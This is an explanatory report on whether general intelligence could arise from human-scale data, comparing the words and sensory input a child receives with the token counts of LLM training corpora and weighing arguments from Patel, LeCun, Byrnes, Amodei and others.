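# How much data does general intelligence need? A human lifetime's experience compared with today's AI training corpora

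## What exactly is in dispute?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words between birth and adulthood, while a leading model takes in tens to hundreds of trillions. Yet people become generally intelligent on the smaller amount. Some researchers conclude that engineers could build a general AI with modest resources and something like a human upbringing. Others answer that evolution, the senses or the size of the brain explains the difference, and still others that the difference is real but matters little in practice.

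The dispute mixes questions about data, computing power, and whether current methods could lead to general intelligence. Separating them requires a few technical terms.

### The basic terms

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Given "She filled the kettle to make a cup of", a good model puts most of the probability on "tea", some on "coffee" and almost none on "gravel". To produce an answer, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats.

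Those pieces are tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "unlearnable" might split into "un", "learn" and "able". A comma also counts as a token. On average, a token is a little less than one English word.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model works through a huge body of text, the training corpus, and predicts each token from the ones before it. If the sentence about the kettle actually ends with "cocoa", the training procedure adjusts the model slightly to make "cocoa" more probable there, then goes on to the next token. Amii's *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, compares this to sitting a baby in front of a web browser that shows random pages all day, where a technical manual is as likely to come first as a page for young children. Later stages are smaller. The main one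 is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Training adjusts the model's parameters. For example, a formula that predicts the price of a house as a fixed sum plus an amount per square metre has two parameters, and fitting it to past sales means finding the two numbers that give the smallest errors. A language model is a vastly larger formula of the same general sort. Patel estimates that the leading models have roughly five trillion parameters.

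Much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating data and compute as the same quantity. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token, so a model with one billion parameters that goes through 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one program reaches a certain score on a reading test after 100 million words and another needs 10 billion, the first is a hundred times as sample-efficient, a difference of two orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Such comparisons depend on when you start counting the data. Patel's example is a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Samuel Knoche, in the essay *Dissolving the deep learning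 sample efficiency gap*, objects to counting only those hours, because the teenager has already had nearly two decades of general training and the lessons only adjust what that training produced. Patel counts those years as well and still finds a large gap. A learner's prior is whatever it assumes or can already do before it meets the data in question, and comparisons between people and machines often depend on whose prior is left out.

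Once trained, a model can also learn a new task from far less data than its training required. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes an early case in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Given a list of floor areas and house prices that was not in its training data, the model continues the pattern, in effect fitting the two-parameter formula above. This is called in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. A model that needed trillions of tokens to train may then need only a dozen examples of something new, so anyone who calls it "sample-inefficient" has to say which kind of learning they mean.

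### What counts as general intelligence

In this report, general intelligence means the ability to learn and carry out the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with that ability. It doesn't need a body or superhuman skill. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, similarly speaks of a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

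Definitions differ, though, by enough to change whether existing systems qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides this standard into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, taken from the theory behind human intelligence tests. GPT-5, then a leading model but since overtaken, scored 57%. It scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, which is the most relevant of the ten to the question of data.

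In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that AGI has arrived. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, they assess AI's intelligence as one would a person's, through tiers of increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans achieve. They judge that the leading models had already met the lower two.

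Others consider similar systems narrow. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes's (2025) standard is an AI that could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, but still calls it narrow because it cannot do the job of Patel's video editor.

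*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and makes a poor standard. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. The objection to the word "general" has some merit, but it matters less here because the question is how people learn to do what they do from the data they get.

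A definition can also settle the dispute before any evidence comes in. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's computer science site, argues that the capacity to learn is an important part of intelligence, so a system that is bad at learning probably lacks general intelligence, whatever else it can do. Patel mentions a definition that equates intelligence with sample efficiency, and the AI researcher François Chollet's well-known definition is related. Under such definitions, no amount of text could make an inefficient learner generally intelligent. The working definition above requires the ability to learn but doesn't limit how much data is used to acquire it, so it leaves the question open.

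### Four separate claims

People who argue about data and general intelligence are usually defending or attacking one of these claims, and often slide from one to another:

1. Some learning method, perhaps one that nobody has found yet, could reach general intelligence on human-scale data: at most a few hundred million words, plus what the senses deliver to one person growing up.
2. Today's methods could do so, if developers gave them that amount of data.
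3. A system that learned from so little would also need little computing power.
4. Very large corpora are one sufficient route to general intelligence, whether or not a thriftier route exists.

General intelligence may be possible with human-scale data even if today's methods can't achieve it, because the method that works may not have been invented yet. The human case is the main argument for this possibility, but it gives no indication of how long it would take to find such a method.

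A learning method that needs less data does not necessarily need less computation either. By the rule of thumb above, a developer who cuts the corpus to a tenth and makes the network ten times larger performs the same number of operations. A learner that went over each sentence a thousand times would perform far more. Finding a method that needs little data also would not show that methods needing much more data fail, so someone can believe that an efficient method exists and that AI companies will reach general intelligence without it.

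Byrnes accepts that human-scale data and little computing power could suffice for general intelligence, but rejects both today's methods and the very large corpus as the way to reach it. Byrnes argues that the human brain proves a much more powerful kind of learning algorithm exists, and that this algorithm would run on surprisingly little hardware. Byrnes guesses that roughly one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough for a system of human level and speed, including its training from scratch. The guess rests on opinions about which computations the brain performs, and *Foom & Doom 1* does not argue for it in detail. Byrnes gives language models no chance of getting there, however much data and further training they receive.

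*AI Learning Efficiency* reaches the same four conclusions but has different concerns. It complains that the companies' talk of imminent AGI is hype, and that their data centres draw money and researchers away from work that might produce an efficient learner. Byrnes fears that such a learner will appear suddenly, within reach of tens of thousands of people and firms. The Wellesley essay also infers too much from the data gap. Language models' inefficient learning is good evidence that they do not learn as children do, but the essay needs its premise about what intelligence is to conclude that larger models will never be generally intelligent.

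Amodei takes nearly the opposite view. He agrees that people do not see trillions of words and that models, which start from random numbers, need much more training than people do. He calls this a genuine puzzle but says it probably doesn't matter. He thinks a very large and broad corpus, a great deal of compute and a training objective that keeps working at scale are enough, and he puts the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%.

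Patel put to Amodei an objection loosely attributed to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning: a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn Excel, so the companies are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to produce general skill, just as varied web text did, and that nobody intends to teach every program one by one. If he is right, the need for task-by-task training should fall as the range of training tasks widens. His company sells models built this way, which is a reason to look for that evidence rather than rely on his confidence. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum calls the whole commercial programme a "bet" that superhuman AI could emerge from patterns in language at sufficient scale. He thinks intelligence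 involves far more than language and sets out another route.

Patel's position shows that a "sufficient route" can be direct or indirect. In June 2026 Patel argued that making current models bigger cannot bring them to human sample efficiency, and left open whether that would hold the companies back. By November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel still says that the models lack basic learning capabilities, but has revised the estimate of how soon they will be able to do AI research and so invent whatever is missing. On this view, very large corpora would lead to general intelligence indirectly, by producing a model good enough to design a better learner.

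The line between today's methods and new ones is unclear. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes keeping artificial neural networks but making them enormous relative to the amount of data, training them in unusually large steps, and using small, diverse and heavily filtered datasets. It predicts that these networks would learn efficiently and generalise as people do. The proposal combines familiar techniques in a new way, so a success would support the second claim on a loose reading, but only the first on a strict reading.

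### From the child machine to web text

The idea of raising a machine like a child is as old as the field. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in typed conversation, and guessed that this would take a program of about 10^9 binary digits, half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it. Turing proposed instead to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it, and assumed as a first approximation that this would take about as much work as educating a human child. He did not expect the first child machine to be good. Experimenters would try one design after another, a process he compared to evolution but hoped would be faster, because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can choose the next change accordingly. He thought the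 machine could do without eyes and legs as long as it and its teacher could communicate in both directions, and cited the example of Helen Keller, the deafblind American author. He also thought that the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already, though they would need more storage. Turing thus made early versions of the claims that human-scale data and modest computing power are enough. His evidence was thin, since he had taught only one small child machine "a few things", by a method too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. The approach still has followers, and the University of Rochester's *How artificial general intelligence could learn like a human* (2025) describes researchers who imitate children's curiosity and gradual learning.

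Between about 2018 and 2020, the leading companies instead trained their models on more and broader text. Amodei recalls that OpenAI trained GPT-1 on something like a billion words of mostly literary text, and that its skill carried over poorly to other kinds of writing. For GPT-2, the company used web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, and the model began to generalise only with that broader text. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with a corpus of about 500 billion tokens, according to *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023). Frank, a Stanford University psychologist who studies how children learn language, observed that in-context learning seemed to appear only with very large amounts of training data, and that a field that had embraced scale had not made sample efficiency a priority.

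## How much data does a person take in, and how much does a leading model?

GPT-3's 500 billion tokens, a 2020 figure, would make a small corpus today, but there is no sign of similar growth in the amount of speech children hear. The size of the gap therefore depends on which year's models are compared. It depends even more on whether the child's total includes only words or everything the senses take in.

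### The words a child hears

Between 2006 and 2009, researchers recorded 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area. About once a month, each family's child, aged between two months and four years, wore a small recorder in a pocket for a day, and software estimated how many words adults spoke nearby. The average was about 12,300 words in a 12-hour day, or roughly 4.5 million a year. The count includes talk the child overheard within about ten feet, but leaves out television, other children and people talking over each other.

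After the first few months, the rate at which children heard words hardly changed with age, but it varied widely between families. Children whose mothers had a college degree heard about 24% more words than the rest. The difference between the most and least talkative 2% of families would add up to 30 million words over four years.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many words a child takes in by the age of 12. BabyLM is a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child gets. Its organisers took a range of 2 to 7 million words a year from the Denver study, which gives 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, and rounded this up to 100 million. The estimate extrapolates from toddlers to twelve-year-olds and makes no separate allowance for school or reading.

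One day a month is also a small sample. In *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) put cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes with 17 infants. They recorded 12 to 14 hours a day for a median of 944 days, producing about 1.18 million hours of raw sound and video. They found that each household has a stable vocabulary of its own, which occasional recordings miss.

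The Princeton team has finished processing the speech around eight of the children and has used it to train a learning program. Their paper, *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), reports about 6 to 27 million words per child over a median of 960 days. Assuming 960 days for every child, that is roughly 6,000 to 28,000 words a day. The Denver average falls well inside that range, and a child at the top would pass 100 million words before the age of ten. These totals are imperfect too, because fixed microphones miss what a child hears in the car, at nursery or at a grandparent's house, and software transcribed the speech.

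Estimates that run to adulthood involve more guesswork. Patel's estimate of 200 million words, given on the Dwarkesh Podcast, assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, which works out to about 15 waking hours a day over 18 years. That is twice the hourly rate in Denver. The rate is defensible, since other home studies of young English-speaking children found averages from 972 to 2,729 words an hour, and reading can make up much of the difference from Denver. At 250 words a minute, reading for an hour a day between the ages of 8 and 18 adds about 55 million words.

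*A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) assumes a soft upper limit of a million words a month for an American child, or 216 million by the age of 18. The Denver rate, continued unchanged to the same age and without any reading, gives 81 million. *AI Learning Efficiency* deliberately overestimates by assuming a hundred words a minute for 12 hours every day, nearly six times the Denver average, but even that gives only 105 million by the age of four. The serious estimates for a whole childhood therefore differ by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the gap between people and leading models.

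It is much less certain how much a child learns from each word. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), a word from the television may teach a child less than a word from a parent who is pointing at the thing it names, and it is unclear what a realistic child's dataset should contain. Warstadt and colleagues note that the amount of speech adults address to children can also differ by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups. Their figure of 100 million words counts all speech in a child's surroundings, including speech not addressed to the child.

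### Published corpora and the size of the gap

Companies with the strongest models generally keep the size of their corpora secret, so the best public evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Knoche lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The table below converts some of these to words, at three quarters of a word per token, and divides the results by the two human totals. The first row represents a large corpus from about 2023, and the last represents a secret corpus of 200 trillion tokens, a size within the range Patel considers likely.

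| Corpus | Words | Multiple of 100 million words (childhood) | Multiple of 200 million words (to adulthood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large corpus of about 2023 | 1 trillion | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 11 trillion | 110,000 | 56,000 |
| Qwen 3 | 27 trillion | 270,000 | 135,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 trillion | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 200 trillion tokens | 150 trillion | 1,500,000 | 750,000 |

Estimates of the gap differ mainly because training corpora have grown. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned from just over 3 billion words, only about thirty times as many as a person encounters in childhood. Warstadt and colleagues put the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, and the upper figure, ten thousand times, matches a corpus of about a trillion words. Patel's "close to a million fold" would require a corpus of around 200 trillion tokens, and nobody outside the companies can check whether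 one exists. For models with published corpora, the gap is between about 50,000 and 300,000 times.

These totals are hard to compare because the big corpora include computer code and many languages, while a child usually learns one or two languages and no code. Repetition also complicates the comparison. BabyLM's organisers did not count repeated passes through the same text as new data, so a competitor could go over the 100 million words many times. Recent editions allow ten passes, or up to a billion words in total. Developers of large models may also repeat their better text, and a published token total does not always show how much of it was new.

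People also go over old material when they remember or rehearse something. In a comment on Knoche's essay, Byrnes argues that this replaces new data instead of adding to it, because someone replaying yesterday's events is mostly not attending to anything new. On that view, the fair human total is everything that fits into a person's waking hours, including rehearsal, and it is still small.

### What the eyes deliver

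Words are a tiny part of what reaches a child. Yann LeCun (2024), a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a talk at Harvard that the rest reverses the comparison:

1. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. At 10 bytes a second each, they carry 20 million bytes a second.
2. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
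3. Multiplying the two gives about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes of visual data.
4. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes per token, holds 2 × 10^13 bytes.
5. The child has therefore received about 57 times as much data as the model, which LeCun rounds to 50.

At this rate, the eyes would take in as much data as the whole corpus in under 300 hours, although a person would need 170,000 years to read it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the physical world, not from language.

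The doubtful number in LeCun's estimate is the 10 bytes a second for each optic nerve fibre. Koch, McLean and colleagues measured this rate in guinea pigs in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006). They laid retinas on an array of electrodes, showed them films of natural scenes, and recorded the electrical pulses of the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. To separate information from noise, they repeated each film dozens of times and checked which parts of a cell's response were the same each time. Depending on its type, a cell sent 6 to 13 bits a second. LeCun's 10 bytes are 80 bits, about eight times the middle of that range.

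A human retina has roughly a million ganglion cells and, according to an estimate extrapolated from another animal, transmits about as fast as an Ethernet connection, usually taken to mean 10 million bits a second. Rates vary with the species and with what the eye is looking at. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea pig cells in earlier work, but only about 2 to 3 for rabbit cells that responded to flashing spots.

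Knoche used the 2006 measurement to redo LeCun's calculation for a twelve-year-old. One eye sends about 10 million bits a second. The second eye sees mostly the same scene, so Knoche assumes it adds only 20%, for a total of 12 million bits a second. Over 200 million waking seconds, that comes to 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or about 300 terabytes. A 2026 corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, takes up 80 terabytes, which reduces the child's lead to a factor of about four.

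That comparison is still uneven, because 16 bits per token measures storage, while Koch and colleagues measured information. Text is predictable. After "She filled the kettle to make a cup of", for example, a reader can mostly predict the next word. Good compression reduces English to around one bit per character, so a token of four characters holds about 4 bits of information. This shrinks the corpus to a quarter of its size and raises the child's lead from about four times to about fifteen, which is a fairer comparison. It still assumes that every fibre carries separate information.

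LeCun has since lowered the estimate too and no longer uses the fifty-fold figure, though it still circulates. The slides in LeCun (2025), from September, and LeCun (2026), from April, use 1 byte a second per fibre and a corpus of 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each. This gives the four-year-old about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes and the model 0.9 × 10^14, a ratio of 1.3. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun told an audience in Paris that the two amounts were about the same.

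### Why the unit changes the answer

A child who spends three hours in the kitchen receives more than a hundred billion bits through the optic nerves, at the rate Koch and colleagues estimated. Most of those bits are redundant, meaning that they could have been predicted from the rest, because objects such as the table stay in the same place. Neighbouring cells in the retina also respond to overlapping patches of the scene, so their signals partly repeat each other. Koch and colleagues knew about this overlap but did not correct for it, so the true information rate must be lower than their total.

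The brain also discards a great deal. *The restless brain* gives rough figures for successive stages of vision: 10 billion bits a second arrive at the retina, about a million leave it, 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes, and 100 or fewer enter awareness. LeCun told Fridman that 10^15 bytes had reached the child's visual cortex by the age of four. At the cortical rate in *The restless brain*, less than a ten-thousandth of that would have reached it.

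The next table multiplies these rates by the 200 million seconds a child has been awake by age 12, then divides the totals by the size of a 40-trillion-token corpus. The child's total is larger than the corpus at one stage but smaller at the next.

| Stage of vision | Bits per second | Multiple of the corpus as stored (16 bits per token) | Multiple of the corpus after compression (4 bits per token) |
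|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10 billion | 3,100 | 12,500 |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 rate | 160 million | 50 | 200 |
| Optic nerves, Knoche's correction | 12 million | 4 | 15 |
| Optic nerves, *The restless brain* | 1 million | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Awareness | 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 |

Which row to use depends on the purpose. The last row probably understates the child's data, because the brain may well learn from signals that never reach awareness. The first row overstates it, because most of that light never reaches the brain as a signal.

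*On the efficiency of human intelligence* starts with an estimate near the top of the table, about 26 billion bits a second, based on 576 million pixels per eye at 23 bits each. It then calculates that a three-year-old would need to take in only 474,000 bits a second to match the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023. Even the corrected figure for the optic nerves is far above that. But corpora have grown, and for 40 trillion tokens the same calculation gives 13.5 million bits a second, slightly more than Knoche's estimate for both eyes.

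The essay notes that text is redundant too, a point critics of LeCun's calculation often miss. People write repeatedly about the same sports, wars and diets. It adds that repetition may help a learner find out what matters, in which case subtracting all of it from either total would be wrong.

Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from birth to adulthood, including sensory input. A 40-trillion-token corpus is roughly a hundred to a few thousand times larger. Spread over 18 years of waking life, 10 to 100 billion tokens is only about 30 to 300 a second, whereas Knoche's 12 million bits a second would fill 750,000 tokens of 16 bits each. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands because they measure different things. Converting a photograph into a few hundred tokens discards most of the pixels, so any count of sensory tokens depends on a prior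 choice about how much of a scene to keep.

In the same podcast, Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of it may hold more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that language only approximately describes what people perceive and imagine, and leaves out much of what they know about objects and movement. Both points seem right to me, but they imply that there is no fixed rate for converting between bytes of language and bytes of vision. Byrnes points out that developers now train leading models on images as well as text, so a count that includes the child's vision should also include the model's images, though nobody in this exchange has a figure for how much those add.

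### People born blind or deaf

People who lack a sense offer a more direct test. If the volume of sensory data explained human intelligence, people who receive much less of it should be less intelligent. Patel and Byrnes both say that such people are not. Byrnes guesses, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of all sensory data, which would leave a blind person with less than 1% of what a sighted person receives. Neither cites studies, but there is a good deal of research on the question. It supports them on blindness and partly supports them on deafness, but there is little on people who are both deaf and blind.

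Children born blind tend to say their first words some months later than sighted children. They can also take longer to grasp spatial relations, or to work out what another person does and doesn't know. Most of those with no other disability catch up in vocabulary and grammar during childhood, and blind adults perform normally on tests of verbal ability. They even know how "glance", "peek" and "stare" differ, which they must have learned largely from how other people use the words. Many children born blind also have neurological conditions, though, and researchers usually exclude these children from studies to isolate the effect of blindness.

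It is harder to say how much data a blind child loses. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together double the visual total, in which case blindness would remove about half the stream, not 99% of it. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* roughly estimates touch alone at 4 million bits a second, assuming one bit a second for each of 4 million receptors, which is a third of Knoche's figure for the eyes. So blindness shows that general intelligence does not require vision, but not that a person could do without rich sensory experience altogether.

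Deafblindness would be the stronger test, but the famous cases are weaker evidence than they look. Helen Keller, whom Turing cited, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, after more than a year of ordinary experience, and had already begun to speak. People who are deafblind from birth are rare, and many of them acquire only limited language, so Byrnes's statement that deafblind people are about as capable as everyone else is too broad. Their difficulties do not prove that touch carries too little information, because the causes of deafblindness often damage the brain as well, and that damage or a shortage of suitable teaching could explain the limited language.

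Deafness is the most informative case, because some deaf children miss only sound while others miss language as well. Those whose parents sign to them from birth reach early language milestones at about the usual ages. They also do about as well as hearing children on tests of whether they understand that other people can hold false beliefs. But more than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom know a sign language when the child is born. Hearing aids and cochlear implants help many of these children learn speech, but results vary widely, and some reach school age with little command of any language.

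The harm from learning a first language late can last for life. Adults who did so make more grammatical errors than native signers, even after decades of daily signing. Starting to sign late doesn't fully explain this, because people who went deaf after learning to speak, and started signing just as late, do considerably better. Learning a language early, whether spoken or signed, seems to prepare a person for later ones. Children without an early language also tend to fall behind in reading and in understanding other people's beliefs.

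A deaf child in this position still receives all of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, while a blind child receives none of it and, with language, usually does well. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence comes from the number of bits arriving through the eyes. It doesn't show that words alone would be enough, since these children all have bodies, handle objects and live among people. Growing up without early language doesn't make people unintelligent either. Many reason normally about shapes and practical problems, and some deaf children invent gesture systems to use with their families.

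Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent, so even that total would be more than a person needs. They plausibly do take in fewer, because deaf children overhear much less conversation than hearing children do, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Counting signs would exaggerate it, because one sign can express what English spreads over several words. Signers therefore convey ideas about as fast as speakers do, even though a sign takes longer to produce than a spoken word.

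## What is the argument that a lifetime's experience could be enough?

Whatever the right total for the senses, everyone who has become generally intelligent, hearing or deaf, had only one lifetime to learn in. The argument for general AI from human-scale data starts there:

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. Each of them became so on human-scale data.
3. The brain does this by a physical process, and a machine could carry out an equivalent one.
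4. So some learning method reaches general intelligence on human-scale data.

People are generally intelligent almost by definition, since the standard is what people can do. The claim that a lifetime's experience is enough data holds only if whatever a newborn is born with counts as part of the learning method rather than the data. A machine would need some equivalent of what evolution gave babies.

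Children also choose some of their own data. A toddler who wonders what is in a drawer can open it, and a child who doesn't know a word can ask what it means. A machine trained only on a recording of that childhood couldn't choose what to look at next, so it might need more data.

The mathematician Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding relies on physics that no computer can reproduce. Few AI researchers agree, and the dispute over data rarely depends on whether he is right.

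If the premises hold, a suitable method is possible, but it may be complicated, far from discovery or expensive to run. Similarly, spiders turn digested flies into silk at room temperature, so we know some process can do it, but after decades of work no manufacturer matches the best natural silk at a low price.

The Wellesley essay *AI Learning Efficiency* gives the plainest version of the argument. Its author has a four-month-old who will learn to speak without first taking in all the text of Wikipedia. The essay infers that a system able to learn language from only millions of tokens would have to start from a model that had already seen far more, or else use different techniques. It suggests one such technique might be to train a world model (a learned simulator that predicts what will happen next) on several senses at once and then attach a language model to it. It concludes that general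 AI needs breakthroughs in basic research that bigger data centres won't supply. But this assumes that current techniques can't be made to work with so little data. Only experiments can settle that, and the essay reports none.

### A simple core of intelligence?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, infers much more from the human case. In *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered. He thinks companies make up for this with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

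Once somebody has the core working well enough to impress anyone, Byrnes expects that turning it into superintelligence will take very little further research, perhaps 30 person-years at most. A small group could do that in two years or much less. He compares this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes little more.

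His evidence is that humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, although none of these has any obvious connection to life on the African savannah. This is good evidence that the brain's way of learning is general, because natural selection can't have produced a separate program for rocket design. It is weaker evidence that the method is simple, because a complicated collection of mechanisms could also be general.

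Byrnes adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that the brain's whole design has to fit into a small genome. The short time since the two lineages split limits how much can be new in the human brain. But the parts that people share with chimpanzees took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and may be very complex.

Byrnes's claim that nobody has found the method is better supported. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the brain's circuits do, and the simulations based on them are toys. Byrnes argues that a correct and complete theory would produce a program that can do what the brain does. However, a correct theory might also look like a toy until somebody ran it on a large enough computer, as artificial neural networks did for decades. Byrnes can answer this objection only by relying on his separate, disputed claim that the brain's method needs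 very little computing power.

A commenter replying to the essay disputes the inference that a simple method would arrive suddenly. The core of today's language models is simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, the commenter writes, but reaching it took many years of research. The commenter predicts that weaker versions of any new method will come first. These would need huge computing clusters and might work alongside language models, so people would notice them well before anyone could build a superintelligence in a basement.

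Byrnes sees nothing that could hold such a weak version back for long. He expects that once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, they will quickly fill in the details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. The history of his own example favours the reply, though. Chess and Go programs took many years to improve from weak amateur play to the level of the best humans, and AlphaZero came at the end of that process.

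### How uniform is the cortex?

Much of Byrnes's case for simplicity depends on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, which together run a single learning algorithm. He also calls it "randomly-initialized", meaning that it starts without useful content, like an untrained neural network. If both descriptions are right, engineers need to find only one algorithm, which would then learn the content from experience.

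Several findings support the idea of a common algorithm. In newborn ferrets, researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals treated the signals as sight. In people born blind, the "visual" cortex responds to Braille and to spoken language. Babies who have a stroke in the left half of the brain, where most people process language, usually develop language in the right half.

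Other findings count against a strict version of the claim. Regions of the cortex differ in cell density, layer thickness and connections. In the motor cortex, one of the six layers is hard to make out. Anatomists also disagree about whether the repeating columns are working units or just a by-product of development.

The cortex is also partly trained at birth. Chemical signals begin to mark out its regions in the embryo before any input arrives from the senses. Newborn monkeys that have never seen light already have alternating stripes of cells in the visual cortex that favour one eye or the other. Before birth, the retina also produces its own waves of activity, which help to organise the connections and so, in effect, train the visual system before the animal can see anything.

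Byrnes's "more-or-less" allows for these regional differences. A defender can treat them as different settings of one algorithm, just as two neural networks can differ in size but learn by the same procedure. The rewired ferrets fit that reading, but the maps in their redirected cortex were less orderly than normal ones, which suggests that the settings matter. Nobody knows how much worse a machine would do with the wrong settings.

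Even a perfectly uniform cortex wouldn't fully explain human intelligence, because mice and cats have a cortex built on the same general plan. Something else must account for the difference, such as the size of the human brain, our long childhood or the company of other people. Some critics of Byrnes suspect that today's AI models already build a predictive model of the world, much as the cortex does. They suspect the models lack an equivalent of the deeper brain regions that drive and direct learning. If the critics are right, researchers may need to add to existing systems but not replace them. Byrnes includes some of those deeper regions in his account, but he thinks the cortex is the key to human intelligence.

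### What a person owes to everyone else

One could object that the data behind a person's abilities should include the experience of billions of other people, not just her own lifetime's. No single person invented farming or science, and people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone planted a field. A student who learns calculus in a few months today relies on mathematicians who spent centuries finding the ideas and on teachers who found better ways to explain them.

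The basic argument still holds despite this objection, because culture reaches a person only through what she hears, reads, sees and does, so the count of her own data already includes it. A machine could read the same textbooks. But the objection does mean that "human-scale data" has to refer to how the data was chosen as well as how much there is. Two hundred million words of conversation, lessons and books that people have chosen or adapted for a learner are more useful to that learner than the same number picked at random from the web.

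It weakens Byrnes's version more, because he credits the brain's algorithm with inventing science as well as learning it. A billion lifetimes at 200 million words each comes to 2 × 10^17 words, over a thousand times as many as the hypothetical 200-trillion-token corpus contains. Most of those words repeated what somebody had already said, so the amount of useful data is much smaller. Still, inventing science took far more than one lifetime's experience, and the human case gives no reason to think that a single machine could do it with 200 million words.

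Byrnes notes that children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not do the same. The Nicaraguan case shows that children do more than imitate, but it also shows how much they need each other to create a language. Nicaraguan Sign Language arose after schools brought many deaf children together, and younger pupils made its grammar more systematic than it was when they arrived. The gestures that isolated deaf children invent at home have some structure but don't amount to a full language.

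A group of machines could presumably develop a culture too, and Byrnes discusses groups of AIs founding companies or running large projects. But the relevant amount of data is then the group's total over however many generations it needs. If the machines start from human culture instead, they depend on a record that billions of people made.

### Why has nobody found it?

A method that learned from a hundred-thousandth of the data would be worth a fortune. AI companies employ thousands of researchers and spend billions of dollars a year, so if a simple method existed, someone would surely have found it by now.

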